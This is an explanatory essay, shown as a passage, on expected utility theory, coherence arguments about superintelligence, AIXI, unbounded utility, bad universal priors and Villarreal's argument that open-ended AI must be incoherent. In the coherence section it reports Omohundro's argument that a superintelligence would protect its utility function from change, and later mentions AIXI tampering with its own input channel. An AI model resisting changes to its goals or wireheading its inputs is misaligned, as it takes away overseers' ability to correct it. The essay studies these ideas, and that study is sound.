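# Unknown future observations and whether an advanced AI can be a coherent utility maximiser

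## Coherent preferences and three kinds of uncertainty

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of how a rational agent chooses when it is unsure what will happen. For each option, the agent gives every possible outcome a probability and a utility, which is a number for how much it wants that outcome. It multiplies the two numbers for each outcome and adds up the products to get the option's expected utility, then chooses the option with the highest expected utility. If a bet on a fair coin adds 10 units of utility on heads and removes 4 on tails, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the agent prefers the bet to doing nothing.

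Some researchers expect a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, to behave like a coherent utility maximiser. Others reply that an agent capable of real discovery cannot rank its options as a utility maximiser does, because it cannot know what it will observe, or even what kinds of thing it might observe. Both camps use terms from twentieth-century decision theory.

### The axioms and the theorem

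In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive utilities from preferences. They start with an agent that compares lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each outcome. The agent's preferences are coherent if they satisfy four axioms.

Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller choosing among Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, who can probably compare all three. It also gives a harder comparison, between two more people in the world learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty.

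Transitivity rules out cycles. If the traveller likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, she must like Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam.

Independence requires that if the traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, she also prefers a coin toss between Cardiff and a week at home to a coin toss between Bangkok and a week at home. The week at home is equally likely in both coin tosses, so it should not affect her preference. In symbols, if A is better than B, then the mixture pA + (1 − p)C is better than pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1.

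Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some probability p makes the gamble pA + (1 − p)C exactly as good as B for certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many people who deny they would accept any chance of death for ten dollars would still cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a very small chance of death.

The theorem connects these axioms to numbers. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives a compact version for a finite set of outcomes. If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

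Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where L(ω) is the probability that L gives to outcome ω. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit: au + b, with a positive, does the same work as u. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok comes out at 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 it comes out at 4, and her choices are the same on either scale.

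An agent that satisfies the axioms behaves *as if* it maximised expected utility, but it may do so without calculating anything. Bales (2023) uses this weaker reading in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* because predicting behaviour requires nothing stronger. The theorem also leaves open what the agent wants and much of what it does. In one of Bales's examples, an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. These trades look like a cycle, but a utility function fits them if the agent values a banana most at time 1, a carrot most at time 2 and an apple most at time 3. With enough freedom in describing the outcomes, an observer can fit a utility function to any behaviour, so a useful forecast also needs some reason to think one utility function more likely than another.

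The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, which fits roulette better than most real decisions, and it does not establish why an agent should satisfy the axioms.

### States, acts and outcomes

The statistician Leonard Savage dealt with the missing probabilities in *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954), which distinguishes states, outcomes and acts. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. An outcome, which Savage calls a consequence, is anything that may happen to the person choosing. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state.

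In Savage's example, a cook making an omelette has five good eggs in the bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth that may be rotten. The table follows his, with illustrative utilities added in brackets.

| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette (10) | no omelette, five good eggs lost (0) |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (9.5) | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (7.5) |
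| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, a good egg wasted (7) | five-egg omelette (8) |

Each row is complete before anyone cracks the egg, so the cook can rank the acts without knowing the state. If she thinks the egg has a 10 per cent chance of being rotten, the bowl has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, the saucer 9.3, and throwing the egg away 7.1, so she should use the saucer. At 2 per cent, the bowl is better, with an expected utility of 9.8 compared with 9.46 for the saucer. The two are equal when the chance is one in sixteen.

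Savage proved that if an agent's preferences over acts satisfy six axioms, then exactly one probability function over the states, together with a utility function over the outcomes, reproduces those preferences. Here the probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief, and its choices reveal them. For example, someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails thinks heads is more likely. The theorem makes a strong assumption, which is that the agent has preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states. These include "acts" that nobody could choose, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of one that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

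Savage also considered a cook who does not know what her acts will lead to. For example, she may be unsure whether one rotten egg spoils a whole omelette. He wrote that she should then recognise four states instead of two, one for each combination of whether the egg is good or rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette. He similarly treated a chain of decisions as a single act. The cook can decide at the outset to break the egg into the bowl and have toast if that goes wrong. AI researchers call such a plan a policy. Levine defines a policy as a rule for choosing the next action given the history, meaning everything the agent has seen and done so far.

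Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to expect people to settle on one policy for their whole lives in every detail, and he thought that even a picnic or a game of chess was too much to plan this way. In practice, people confine the method to a world small enough for it to work. He could give no general rule for choosing that world well and thought it a matter of judgement and experience.

### Money pumps and Dutch books

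The usual argument for satisfying the axioms is that an agent that violates them will throw away things it values. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) illustrates this with a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to receive a slice of mushroom and pays one cent to have pineapple instead. He then accepts a free swap from pineapple to onion, and another from onion to mushroom. He now has the slice he started with and one cent less, and nothing in his preferences will stop him from repeating the trades. Decision theorists call such a sequence of trades a money pump.

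The diner has followed a dominated strategy, which means that another available strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. He could have kept his mushroom slice and his cent.

Yudkowsky builds a similar trap for violations of independence, using a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. Many also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair offered only if the player wins a coin toss, so holding both preferences violates independence. In the trap, a switch has two settings: A leads to the certain million and B to the 90 per cent gamble. The switch starts at A, and a coin toss decides whether the player gets to play. Before the toss, she faces the second pair and pays a cent to move the switch to B. If she wins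 the toss, she faces the first pair and pays another cent to move it back. Leaving the switch alone would have saved her two cents if she won the toss and one cent if she lost it.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to an agent but together guarantee a loss. It exploits incoherent beliefs, as a money pump exploits incoherent preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who believes both a statement and its negation to degree 0.51. She will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the statement is true, and 51 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she spends $1.02, gets $1 back, and loses two cents whatever happens. The general theorem is that any set of betting prices that violates the axioms of probability allows a Dutch book.

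### The argument about superintelligence

Steve Omohundro applied this reasoning to AI in a 2008 talk. The transcript, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, contains the argument in its essentials, and Yudkowsky later developed it. It has three steps:

1. An agent whose preferences are incoherent can be led into dominated strategies.
2. A superintelligence would avoid dominated strategies.
3. So a superintelligence will look like an expected-utility maximiser.

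For the second step, Omohundro compared AI with markets and evolution. Competitors in a market and rival species exploit only the weaknesses they have already found. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself can look for all its possible weaknesses, and it has a motive to remove each one that takes few enough resources to fix. Bales restates the step without self-modification, arguing that developers work hard to make systems competent, that more competent systems displace less competent ones, and that AI increasingly helps to build AI, all of which should make habits that waste resources less common.

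The word "look" in the third step is deliberate, because Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute. He claims that if a machine much smarter than us still goes in circles somewhere, the circles will be too subtle for us to spot, and we will predict it best by treating it as coherent.

The first two steps have both drawn objections. On the first, Bales notes that nobody has produced a money pump for continuity. The nearest thing is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid an arbitrarily small risk of some terrible outcome, which may be odd but is not a guaranteed loss. The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the case for completeness. On the second step, Bales observes that companies survive in ruthless markets even though their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply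 about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), the threat of loss will lead an agent to make itself coherent only if the agent can detect the inconsistency, the realistic losses are large enough to bother with, the prospect of loss moves it to become coherent, and it can alter its own preferences. Where these conditions hold only in part, there is still a pressure towards coherence, but its strength is unknown.

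The last step in this chain is the prediction that an agent's goals will stay fixed. Omohundro argued that a superintelligence with a utility function will protect that function, because a future version of itself with different goals would act against its present ones. He imagined a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books through a mutation or a malicious suggestion. By the agent's current goals, this change would be a disaster to prevent. Omohundro allowed three exceptions: a utility function that refers to its own stored contents, one so large that deleting unused parts saves valuable memory, and a deliberate change that makes a threat of retaliation credible. His argument assumes that a utility function describes the agent. If no single ranking of outcomes fits the agent's behaviour, it is much less clear what the agent would be preserving.

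### Three kinds of not knowing

"The agent does not know what will happen" can mean several things, and the omelette is enough to tell them apart.

Suppose first that the cook buys from a farm whose records show two rotten eggs in every hundred. She knows the possibilities and has a probability for each. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight described choices with given probabilities as choices under risk, and reserved "uncertainty" for cases where people must judge the odds themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mountaineer who has good weather statistics for the region but must still decide how far they apply to the day of her climb. If she settles on a probability, even a subjective one, she can do the same calculation as the cook.

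Suppose that the eggs come in an unmarked box from an unknown seller. The cook still knows that the egg is either good or rotten, but her evidence does not justify any particular probability. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent in this position should not assign one. They describe its beliefs with a credal set, which contains every probability distribution that the evidence allows. If the cook's set puts the chance of a rotten egg anywhere from 1 to 20 per cent, the bowl is better than the saucer at the lower end of the range and worse at the upper end. Throwing the egg away is the worst option throughout. Expected utility alone no longer settles the choice between the bowl and the saucer, so the cook needs another rule.

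In the last case, the cook lives before anyone has heard of bacteria. An egg can look and smell fresh and still make her family ill, but her table has no column for that state. She has never thought of it, so she has given it no probability, not even a low one. Decision theorists call this unawareness. Savage's method of adding states does not directly help her, because she can only add a state for a question she can ask.

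Unawareness comes in two forms. A person may not suspect that her list of possibilities is incomplete, in which case she will choose exactly as if it were complete. If she does suspect it, she may try to estimate how likely the unlisted possibilities are, and how good or bad, without being able to say what they are. How she could do this, and whether the result would count as a probability, is disputed.

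The cases also differ in what is learned. The cook with the farm's records finds out which column she was in all along when she cracks her egg, whereas biologists added a new column for every cook when they discovered bacteria. Villarreal's argument that an open-ended superintelligence must be incoherent is about an agent that keeps making discoveries that nobody, including the agent, could have predicted.

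## The view that expected utility already covers unknown observations

The standard reply to Villarreal is that an expected-utility maximiser does not have to predict its observations, because it ranks policies. A policy specifies a response to each possible observation, so the agent can compare two policies without knowing which responses it will use. Savage's cook, similarly, can choose to break an egg into a saucer before knowing whether it is rotten.

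### A sensor with an unknown reading

Suppose a resource lies at site A or site B, with a probability of 0.5 each. An agent can search only one site, and searching the right one has a utility of 10. The agent also has a sensor that indicates the right site 80 per cent of the time. The table compares a policy of ignoring the sensor with one of following it.

| Resource is at | Sensor reads | Probability | Payoff of "always search A" | Payoff of "follow the reading" |
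|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.4 | 10 | 10 |
| A | B | 0.1 | 10 | 0 |
| B | A | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | B | 0.4 | 0 | 10 |
| Expected utility | | | 5 | 8 |

"Always search B" is also worth 5, and going against the reading is worth 2. There are no other policies except those that toss a coin, so the agent should follow the reading.

The agent can work out the 8 before it looks at the sensor. At that point it does not know what the reading will be. It also does not know its own next action, since following the reading is equally likely to send it to A or B. The ranking does not depend on knowing either.

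Longer problems have the same structure, but the number of policies grows very quickly. If ten readings come in before the search, there are 1,024 possible sequences of readings, and a policy assigns a site to each. That makes 2^1024 policies, too many for any computer to list. The ranking of policies is still well defined, but a real agent would need some shortcut to find a good one.

### The value of free information

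In the same example, the agent's present belief equals the average of its possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities. If the sensor reads A, the agent's probability that the resource is at A rises from 0.5 to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. If it reads B, the probability falls to 0.2. Each reading has a probability of 0.5, so the average is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

The same result holds when A and B are not equally likely at the start. If the starting probability of A is 0.7, the sensor reads A with probability 0.62, which raises the probability of A to about 0.90, and reads B with probability 0.38, which lowers it to about 0.37. The weighted average is again 0.7. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (2017) includes a short general proof, which needs only the rule for updating on evidence and the fact that the probabilities of the possible observations add up to one. An agent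 that updates this way can be sure that its probability will change, but it cannot expect a rise or a fall on average, because that expectation would already be a reason to change the probability now.

The statistician I. J. Good used this kind of averaging in 1967 to prove that free information never makes a coherent agent worse off in expectation. Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Frank Ramsey had the result earlier in an unpublished note, and that Hosiasson anticipated it in a 1931 paper.

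The proof is short. Take the act that looks best without the information, such as searching A. After any given reading, the agent can still choose that act, so the best act in the light of the reading is at least as good. This holds for every reading, so it also holds on average. In symbols, with P(e) for the probability of reading e and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of act a after that reading,

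Σ P(e) · max EU(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) · EU(a | e),

where each maximum is over the acts. In the example, the left side is 8 and the right side is 5. The two sides are equal when no reading would change the agent's choice. An agent that starts out 90 per cent sure of A still gives A a probability of about 0.69 after a reading of B. It will search A whatever the sensor reads, so its expected utility is 9 with or without the sensor.

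*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists what Good's theorem requires. The agent's acts must not change the probabilities of the states, the agent must later choose as it now plans to, and its prior must be a proper probability distribution, even over an infinite list of possibilities. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". If switching on the sensor destroys the resource half the time, following the reading is worth only 4, and the agent should leave the sensor off. Learning can also hurt a player in a game, where an opponent may respond to what the player has learned. These cases limit Good's theorem but barely weaken the wider reply, because the agent can treat "switch on the sensor and follow it" as a policy worth 4 and rank it below the others.

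A more serious gap is that the agent knows both possible sensor readings and how often each is right, while Villarreal is concerned with observations that nobody has listed. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky separates two stages of the argument for expected utility, first showing that an agent must weight outcomes by something like probabilities, then deciding what those weights should be. To answer Villarreal at the second stage, a defender of expected utility needs a prior that leaves nothing out.

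### AIXI

The best-known attempt to supply one is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Hutter builds the model in stages in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003).

In each cycle of interaction with its environment, the agent outputs an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a number called the reward. The environment determines each percept from the whole history so far, including the latest action. The agent's goal is to maximise its total reward over a lifetime of a fixed number of cycles.

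If the agent knew its environment exactly, it could calculate the reward each policy would earn and pick the policy that earned the most. If it knew only the probability of each possible environment, it could apply the sensor calculation on a larger scale. It would multiply the reward a policy earns in each environment by that environment's probability, add up the results, and choose the policy with the highest total.

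What remains is the case where nobody has supplied the probabilities. For this, Hutter used a prior that Ray Solomonoff had devised for predicting sequences. It covers every environment that a computer program could simulate, and it gives more weight to shorter programs. A program of length ℓ bits has a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. This is a precise version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. In each cycle, AIXI takes the first action of the policy p that maximises

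Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q).

The sum is over all programs q that would have produced the percepts seen so far, and V(p, q) is the reward that p would collect in environment q from now until the end.

Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains that AIXI learns by dropping a program from its sum as soon as the program disagrees with the history. Suppose only three programs were left, one of 10 bits and two of 12 bits. Their weights would be in the ratio 4 : 1 : 1, so the short one would have a probability of two thirds. If the next percept contradicted only the short one, the other two would each have a probability of one half.

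AIXI deals with novelty better than the sensor example suggests. Hutter had in mind an agent with something like a video camera, which would almost never receive the same percept twice. He also allowed for environments in which new aspects keep appearing. AIXI does not need a concept of something before observing it. To AIXI, the first view of bacteria through a microscope is a pattern of pixels. Some programs generate that pattern, so AIXI gave it a probability from the start, even though nothing in AIXI corresponds to the word "bacterium".

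Solomonoff also proved that his method's predictions improve with data. If a computable process generates an infinite sequence of bits, the expected sum of the squared prediction errors is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the process. The sum can be finite only if the errors shrink towards zero, so the predictions approach the true probabilities. Hutter extended the result to an agent that acts, for its predictions of the percepts that follow from the actions it takes.

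AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can build it, and it reasons about its world from outside, which no physical agent can do. Hutter also assumed finitely many possible actions and percepts, bounded rewards and a finite lifetime. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) later replaced rewards with a broad class of utility functions over histories. Within its assumptions, AIXI is a counterexample to the claim that ignorance of future observations is enough to prevent a complete ranking, but this leaves open whether an agent that could exist would have such a ranking.

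### When expected utility has no value

Without the bound on rewards, expected utility can be infinite. For example, an agent might have an endless list of hypotheses, where hypothesis number n has a probability of 2^(−n) and offers a utility of 2^n. Each hypothesis then contributes 1 to the expected utility (½ × 2 for the first, ¼ × 4 for the second, and so on), so the total grows without limit.

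If every policy has infinite expected utility, the agent cannot use expected utility to choose between them. A policy that yields 10 more utility under every hypothesis still has the same expected utility, because infinity plus 10 is infinity. If every second hypothesis offers a loss instead of a gain, the series becomes 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, and the expected utility is undefined because the running total keeps alternating between 1 and 0.

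With probabilities proportional to 4^(−n), the utilities in the example would give a finite sum. But an agent with a prior like AIXI's cannot fix the problem this way, because short programs can describe enormous quantities. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* gives an example for an agent that values happy lives in proportion to their number. For each number m, a program replays everything the agent has observed so far and then simulates a long, happy human life f(m) times, where f grows extremely fast. In the paper's example, f(3) is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with more than seven trillion 3s. Specifying m takes only about log₂ m bits, so the program's weight shrinks only in proportion to 1/m. The products f(m)/m grow without limit, and so does their sum.

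de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proved a general theorem of this kind. He made three main assumptions:

- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment, and some computable function gives a lower limit for each of these probabilities.
- Its utility depends only on the infinite sequence of its percepts.
- Its utility is "computably unbounded" from above. This means that some procedure can look at the beginning of a percept sequence and certify that the utility will be at least a certain number, and that these certified numbers have no ceiling among sequences that begin with the agent's actual history.

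Any computable utility function with no upper limit on those sequences meets the last condition. The theorem is that every policy's expected utility is then infinite or undefined. If the utility function is computably unbounded both above and below, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

The proof constructs environments whose utility grows faster than their probability shrinks. De Blanc first shows that a program can search for percept sequences worth at least any given amount. He then defines B(n) as the largest output of the halting programs among the first n. No program can calculate B, and B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each n, he constructs an environment that agrees with everything the agent has seen and then delivers percepts worth at least B(n), whatever the agent does. The probabilities of these environments have lower bounds whose reciprocals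 are computable, so B(n) exceeds those reciprocals infinitely often. Each time it does, utility multiplied by probability is at least 1, and a series with infinitely many such terms cannot have a finite sum.

More evidence does not help the agent rule out the environments in the proof, because they predicted its history perfectly. The agent also cannot avoid them by acting differently, because they give the same utility under every policy.

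This is a stronger objection to the standard view than the complaint that the agent cannot know its next observation. Even if the agent has a complete prior and unlimited computing power, the ranking fails because the agent both keeps an open mind about what the world might be and has a utility function with no upper limit.

### Ways out of the theorem

One of de Blanc's four suggestions is to let utility depend on the world itself instead of on percepts. He thought the percept assumption was the most questionable in his paper, and compared it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about their families. Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, gave another reason to drop it. AIXI would tamper with its own input channel if it could, so as to observe good things without bringing them about. The theorem no longer applies to an agent whose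 utility depends on the world, but its expected utility can still diverge, as it does in the example above, where the happy lives are part of the world.

Another option is a utility function that no program can compute. De Blanc's example is an agent that values a percept sequence by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. This utility has no upper limit, but its expected value is finite under the sample prior in his paper, because a hypothesis's probability falls much faster than its complexity can rise. It is hard to think of anyone who would want this utility function, and the agent could not calculate its own utility.

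The agent could also consider fewer hypotheses. In an online discussion of de Blanc's earlier theorem, *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?*, one participant proposed an agent that escapes the theorem, and another replied that it did so by leaving out computable hypotheses that fit the data. A related idea is a "leverage penalty", which makes a hypothesis less probable the more utility it offers. Both proposals can make the sum finite. But AIXI was a reply to Villarreal because it included every computable hypothesis. An agent that assigns zero probability to a computable world can never learn that it lives there.

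That leaves bounded utility, which de Blanc called perhaps the simplest approach. If every utility lies between 0 and 1, each hypothesis contributes at most its probability, and the probabilities add up to 1, so expected utility is at most 1. In the toy series, replacing 2^n with 1 − 2^(−n) gives an expected utility of 2/3. An earlier, simpler theorem in de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) implies that a computable utility function has finite expectations in that setting if and only if it is bounded. AIXI avoids divergence because its rewards are bounded and its lifetime is finite, so its total reward cannot exceed a fixed amount. Savage's full system also forces the utility function to be bounded, through its last axiom, which he added to deal with acts that have infinitely many outcomes.

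Unbounded preferences remain a problem even if the agent has no utility function. *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (Christiano, 2022) considers an agent that has only a preference relation over lotteries, which need not be complete or transitive. Suppose there is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before, in the sense that the agent would give up any of them for a coin toss between the next one and some fixed baseline. Christiano builds a lottery with a ½ chance of the baseline, a ¼ chance of the first outcome, a ⅛ chance of the second and so on. He then regroups the lottery into coin tosses, each better than the outcome it replaces, without changing the overall probability of any outcome. If improving every part of a lottery improves the whole, the agent must prefer the lottery to itself.

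A defender of unbounded utility can reject that last principle for lotteries with infinitely many parts, as several people who commented on Christiano's post did. Others object to bounded utility directly. One commenter quoted Yudkowsky, who writes that "the utility function is not up for grabs" and that he loves life without any upper limit. On this view, an agent's wants should not be changed to make a sum converge.

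A bound also changes how an agent behaves. Suppose the maximum utility is 1 and an agent has already secured 0.999. It will refuse any gamble with more than a 0.1 per cent chance of ending at 0, whatever the prize. If the bound is very high, expected utility is finite, but remote possibilities can still dominate it. With a maximum of 10^100, a hypothesis with a probability of 10^(−90) can contribute 10^10, more than most ordinary considerations. Christiano is less worried about this case because he suspects that an agent with large but bounded utilities would mostly keep its options open and try to work out what is going on, which is sensible behaviour anyway.

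Bounded utility is still the best of the four, because it keeps every computable hypothesis and gives every policy a finite value. But the standard view can then no longer claim that the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms leave an agent free to want anything, because an agent that considers every computable world and ranks its policies by expected utility cannot have unbounded, computable preferences over its percepts.

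### How much depends on the prior

A bounded AIXI has a finite expected utility for every policy, but its choices also depend on which programs count as short. That depends on the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program and serves here as the programming language. A program that takes 20 bits on one machine may take 2,000 on another. Hutter wrote in 2003 that AIXI depends "slightly" on the choice of machine.

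That description is fair for prediction. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) notes that changing the machine alters the bound on the number of wrong predictions only by a constant for computable, deterministic sequences, but that AIXI can have no such guarantee. Leike and Hutter (2015) had shown why in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, by constructing priors that include every computable environment and still make AIXI behave absurdly.

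One of these is the "indifference prior". For an agent with a lifetime of m cycles, it comes from a machine that scrambles the agent's first m actions with a random key before they reach the environment. Averaged over all keys, the percepts do not depend on the actions, so every policy has the same expected reward, and AIXI has no reason to prefer one action to another at any point in its life.

The "dogmatic prior" makes AIXI follow almost any computable policy the designer picks. Leike and Hutter add a special environment to the usual mixture and give it most of the weight. This environment behaves exactly like the usual mixture as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, but after a single deviation it gives a reward of 0 for ever. Suppose it has 100 times the weight of the usual mixture, and values run from 0 to 1. An agent that considers deviating then expects to get 0 with a probability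 of about 99 per cent and at most 1 otherwise, so deviating is worth less than 0.01. The agent will therefore stick to the policy as long as it expects the policy to yield more than 0.01. Following the policy never provides any evidence against the special environment, because that environment differs from the usual mixture only after a deviation.

In a repeated version of the sensor problem, such a prior could make AIXI search site A every time, earning 5 on average when it could earn 8. In Leike and Hutter's example, AIXI predicts only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. Good's theorem does not help, because it covers only information that can be gained without loss, and the agent believes it would lose everything by finding out.

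The agent with a dogmatic prior is coherent. It has a probability for every computable environment, updates correctly and maximises expected utility, yet it may never learn anything that would improve its behaviour. This matters for the argument about superintelligence because a forecaster who knows that an agent is coherent, and knows its goal, would still need to know its prior to predict what it will do.

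Leike and Hutter found that the usual standards of optimality for AIXI do not rule out bad priors. One standard is Pareto optimality, which a policy meets if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. They proved that every policy meets this standard when the environments include all the computable ones, because for any policy there is an environment that rewards its choices and punishes a rival's. Another standard is Legg–Hutter intelligence, which is a policy's average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a prior. Some priors give "do nothing" a nearly perfect score.

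AIXI still comes to predict correctly the rewards of the policy it follows, though not of policies it never tries. It also still succeeds in some restricted settings, such as predicting a sequence one step at a time with no concern for later rewards. But it explores too little to correct a bad prior. One remedy is to make it explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats this advice and gives the example of Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter were wary of this remedy because one algorithm that explores enough to approach optimal rewards on average must take actions that it expects to be very damaging or dangerous. An agent that does this is also no longer maximising expected utility by its own prior, so the remedy gives up part of what the standard view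 was meant to defend.

It would be better to find a natural machine and ban the strange ones, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to do so. One proposal is to allow only machines that can simulate, and be simulated by, some standard machine using a few extra bits. But the standard machine must still be chosen, and the rule may not exclude much. Leike and Hutter calculate that a dogmatic machine with the threshold of 0.01 used above needs at most 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The number of extra bits the ordinary machine needs to run the dogmatic machine's programs depends mainly on how complicated the ordinary machine and the chosen policy are, so simple dogmas require few.

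More recent work has not settled the matter. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI's prior as motivated from first principles and "not an arbitrary choice", and treats AIXI as the upper bound on intelligence. The case for favouring simple environments may well be sound, but it does not determine which universal Turing machine the prior should use, and AIXI is the upper bound only if intelligence is measured with the same prior.

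Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proved that taking a weighted average over all universal machines produces exactly the same class of priors as choosing one machine, so a choice of weights replaces the choice of machine. He also proved that the average error of such a predictor, compared with the true source of its data, shrinks towards zero as the data accumulate. A predictor that receives its data regardless of what it does will therefore eventually recover from a bad prior, but an agent with a dogmatic prior may not, because it has to act to get the data that would correct it.

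## The argument that an open-ended superintelligence must be incoherent

Villarreal, an essayist who writes about AI and political economy, developed his argument in blog posts between June 2024 and July 2025. The fullest version is *Superintelligence isn’t Approximated by a Rational Agent* (Villarreal, 2025). Yudkowsky had asked Thornley, a critic of the coherence argument, to describe an agent whose actions are incoherent but not dominated. Villarreal tried to supply one with the example of a scientist who searches for alien life. He concludes that any superintelligence that keeps making discoveries will have incoherent preferences, because its goals will be functions rather than particular states of the world. A function here is anything that turns inputs into outputs, such as a search that turns whatever a telescope picks up into findings.

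### Goals set on abstractions

The argument comes from semiotics, the study of signs. *A Semiotic Critique of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Villarreal, 2024) disputes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In Villarreal's terms, a first-order sign stands for something in the world, and a higher-order sign stands for other signs and the relations between them. One of his examples is a thermostat in which a metal strip bends as the room warms and closes a circuit that starts the air conditioner. The bend is a first-order sign of temperature, the state of the circuit is a first-order sign of cooling, and the switch that links them is a second-order sign.

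A few days later, Villarreal asked what it would mean for an agent to have the goal that the thermostat works. If the agent recorded this goal as "metal bent, air conditioner on", it could screw the metal into a bent position beside an air conditioner that is already running. This would achieve the recorded state, but the metal would no longer indicate the temperature. An agent that wanted to preserve the relation between the two signs would put a heater next to the thermostat. Villarreal calls replacing a relation with a recorded state "sign function collapse". He thinks it explains Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

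Villarreal regards discovery as a case where an agent cannot make this replacement even if it wants to. Physicists who seek a theory of quantum gravity are looking for whatever theory would fill a certain role in physics. They cannot list the theory itself among the things they want, because nobody can yet describe it. He infers that an agent whose goals are all particular states of the world cannot aim at a discovery.

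### Three functions and a time lag

The 2025 essay restates the idea with less semiotics. Villarreal imagines an AI that works mainly through three functions.

Function 1 turns signals from the world (X) into a smaller set of variables (Ψ). It might sort 50 signals into 26 variables, A to Z. He compares it to the perceptron, an early neural network that could tell a picture of a square from a picture of a circle.

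Function 2 takes the variables and produces a set of smaller functions, which he calls Ω. Each estimates one variable from all the others, so Ω₁ estimates A from B through Z, and Ω₂ estimates B from A and C through Z. If A stood for rain, Ω₁ might estimate it from wet streets and open umbrellas. Together these functions are the AI's model of the world.

Function 3 ranks pairs, each made up of an input and a function from Ω, from best to worst. Villarreal told a commenter that each pair amounts to a plan, because it combines present and expected signals with a relation the agent can use to get the result it wants.

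Function 2 needs the output of function 1, so it always runs later. Villarreal writes this as

Ω_t = f(g(X_{t−1})),

where g is function 1 and f is function 2. By the time the AI ranks its options, the signals may have changed, and a variable may no longer stand for what it stood for before. The AI is therefore ranking functions whose inputs it does not have. Villarreal grants that this seldom matters. If the delay is short, the AI can assume that the last signals still hold, or it can estimate the new ones with ordinary probability.

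The delay does matter for inputs that the AI has never received. A world model accepts any values, including combinations that no sensor has recorded. Villarreal calls such inputs "phantom" values. He may never have seen a frog in his bathroom, but he can picture one there because he has seen frogs and bathrooms. A plan might have an excellent result on one phantom input, a fair result on another and a poor result on a third, so it could rank first, fourth or tenth on the AI's list depending on the input.

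Villarreal considers several ways to give the plan a single place and rejects them all:

- The AI could treat the plan as a lottery over its results. He answers that the AI produced all the phantom inputs by the same method and will get no more information about them, so it has no reason to think one likelier than another.
- It could average the results. He calls this arbitrary, because averaging is only one of many operations that reduce a range to a single value, and the AI has to guess the range as well.
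- It could rank the plan by its description, or by a number that stands for it. It would then be ranking a label and not what the plan does.
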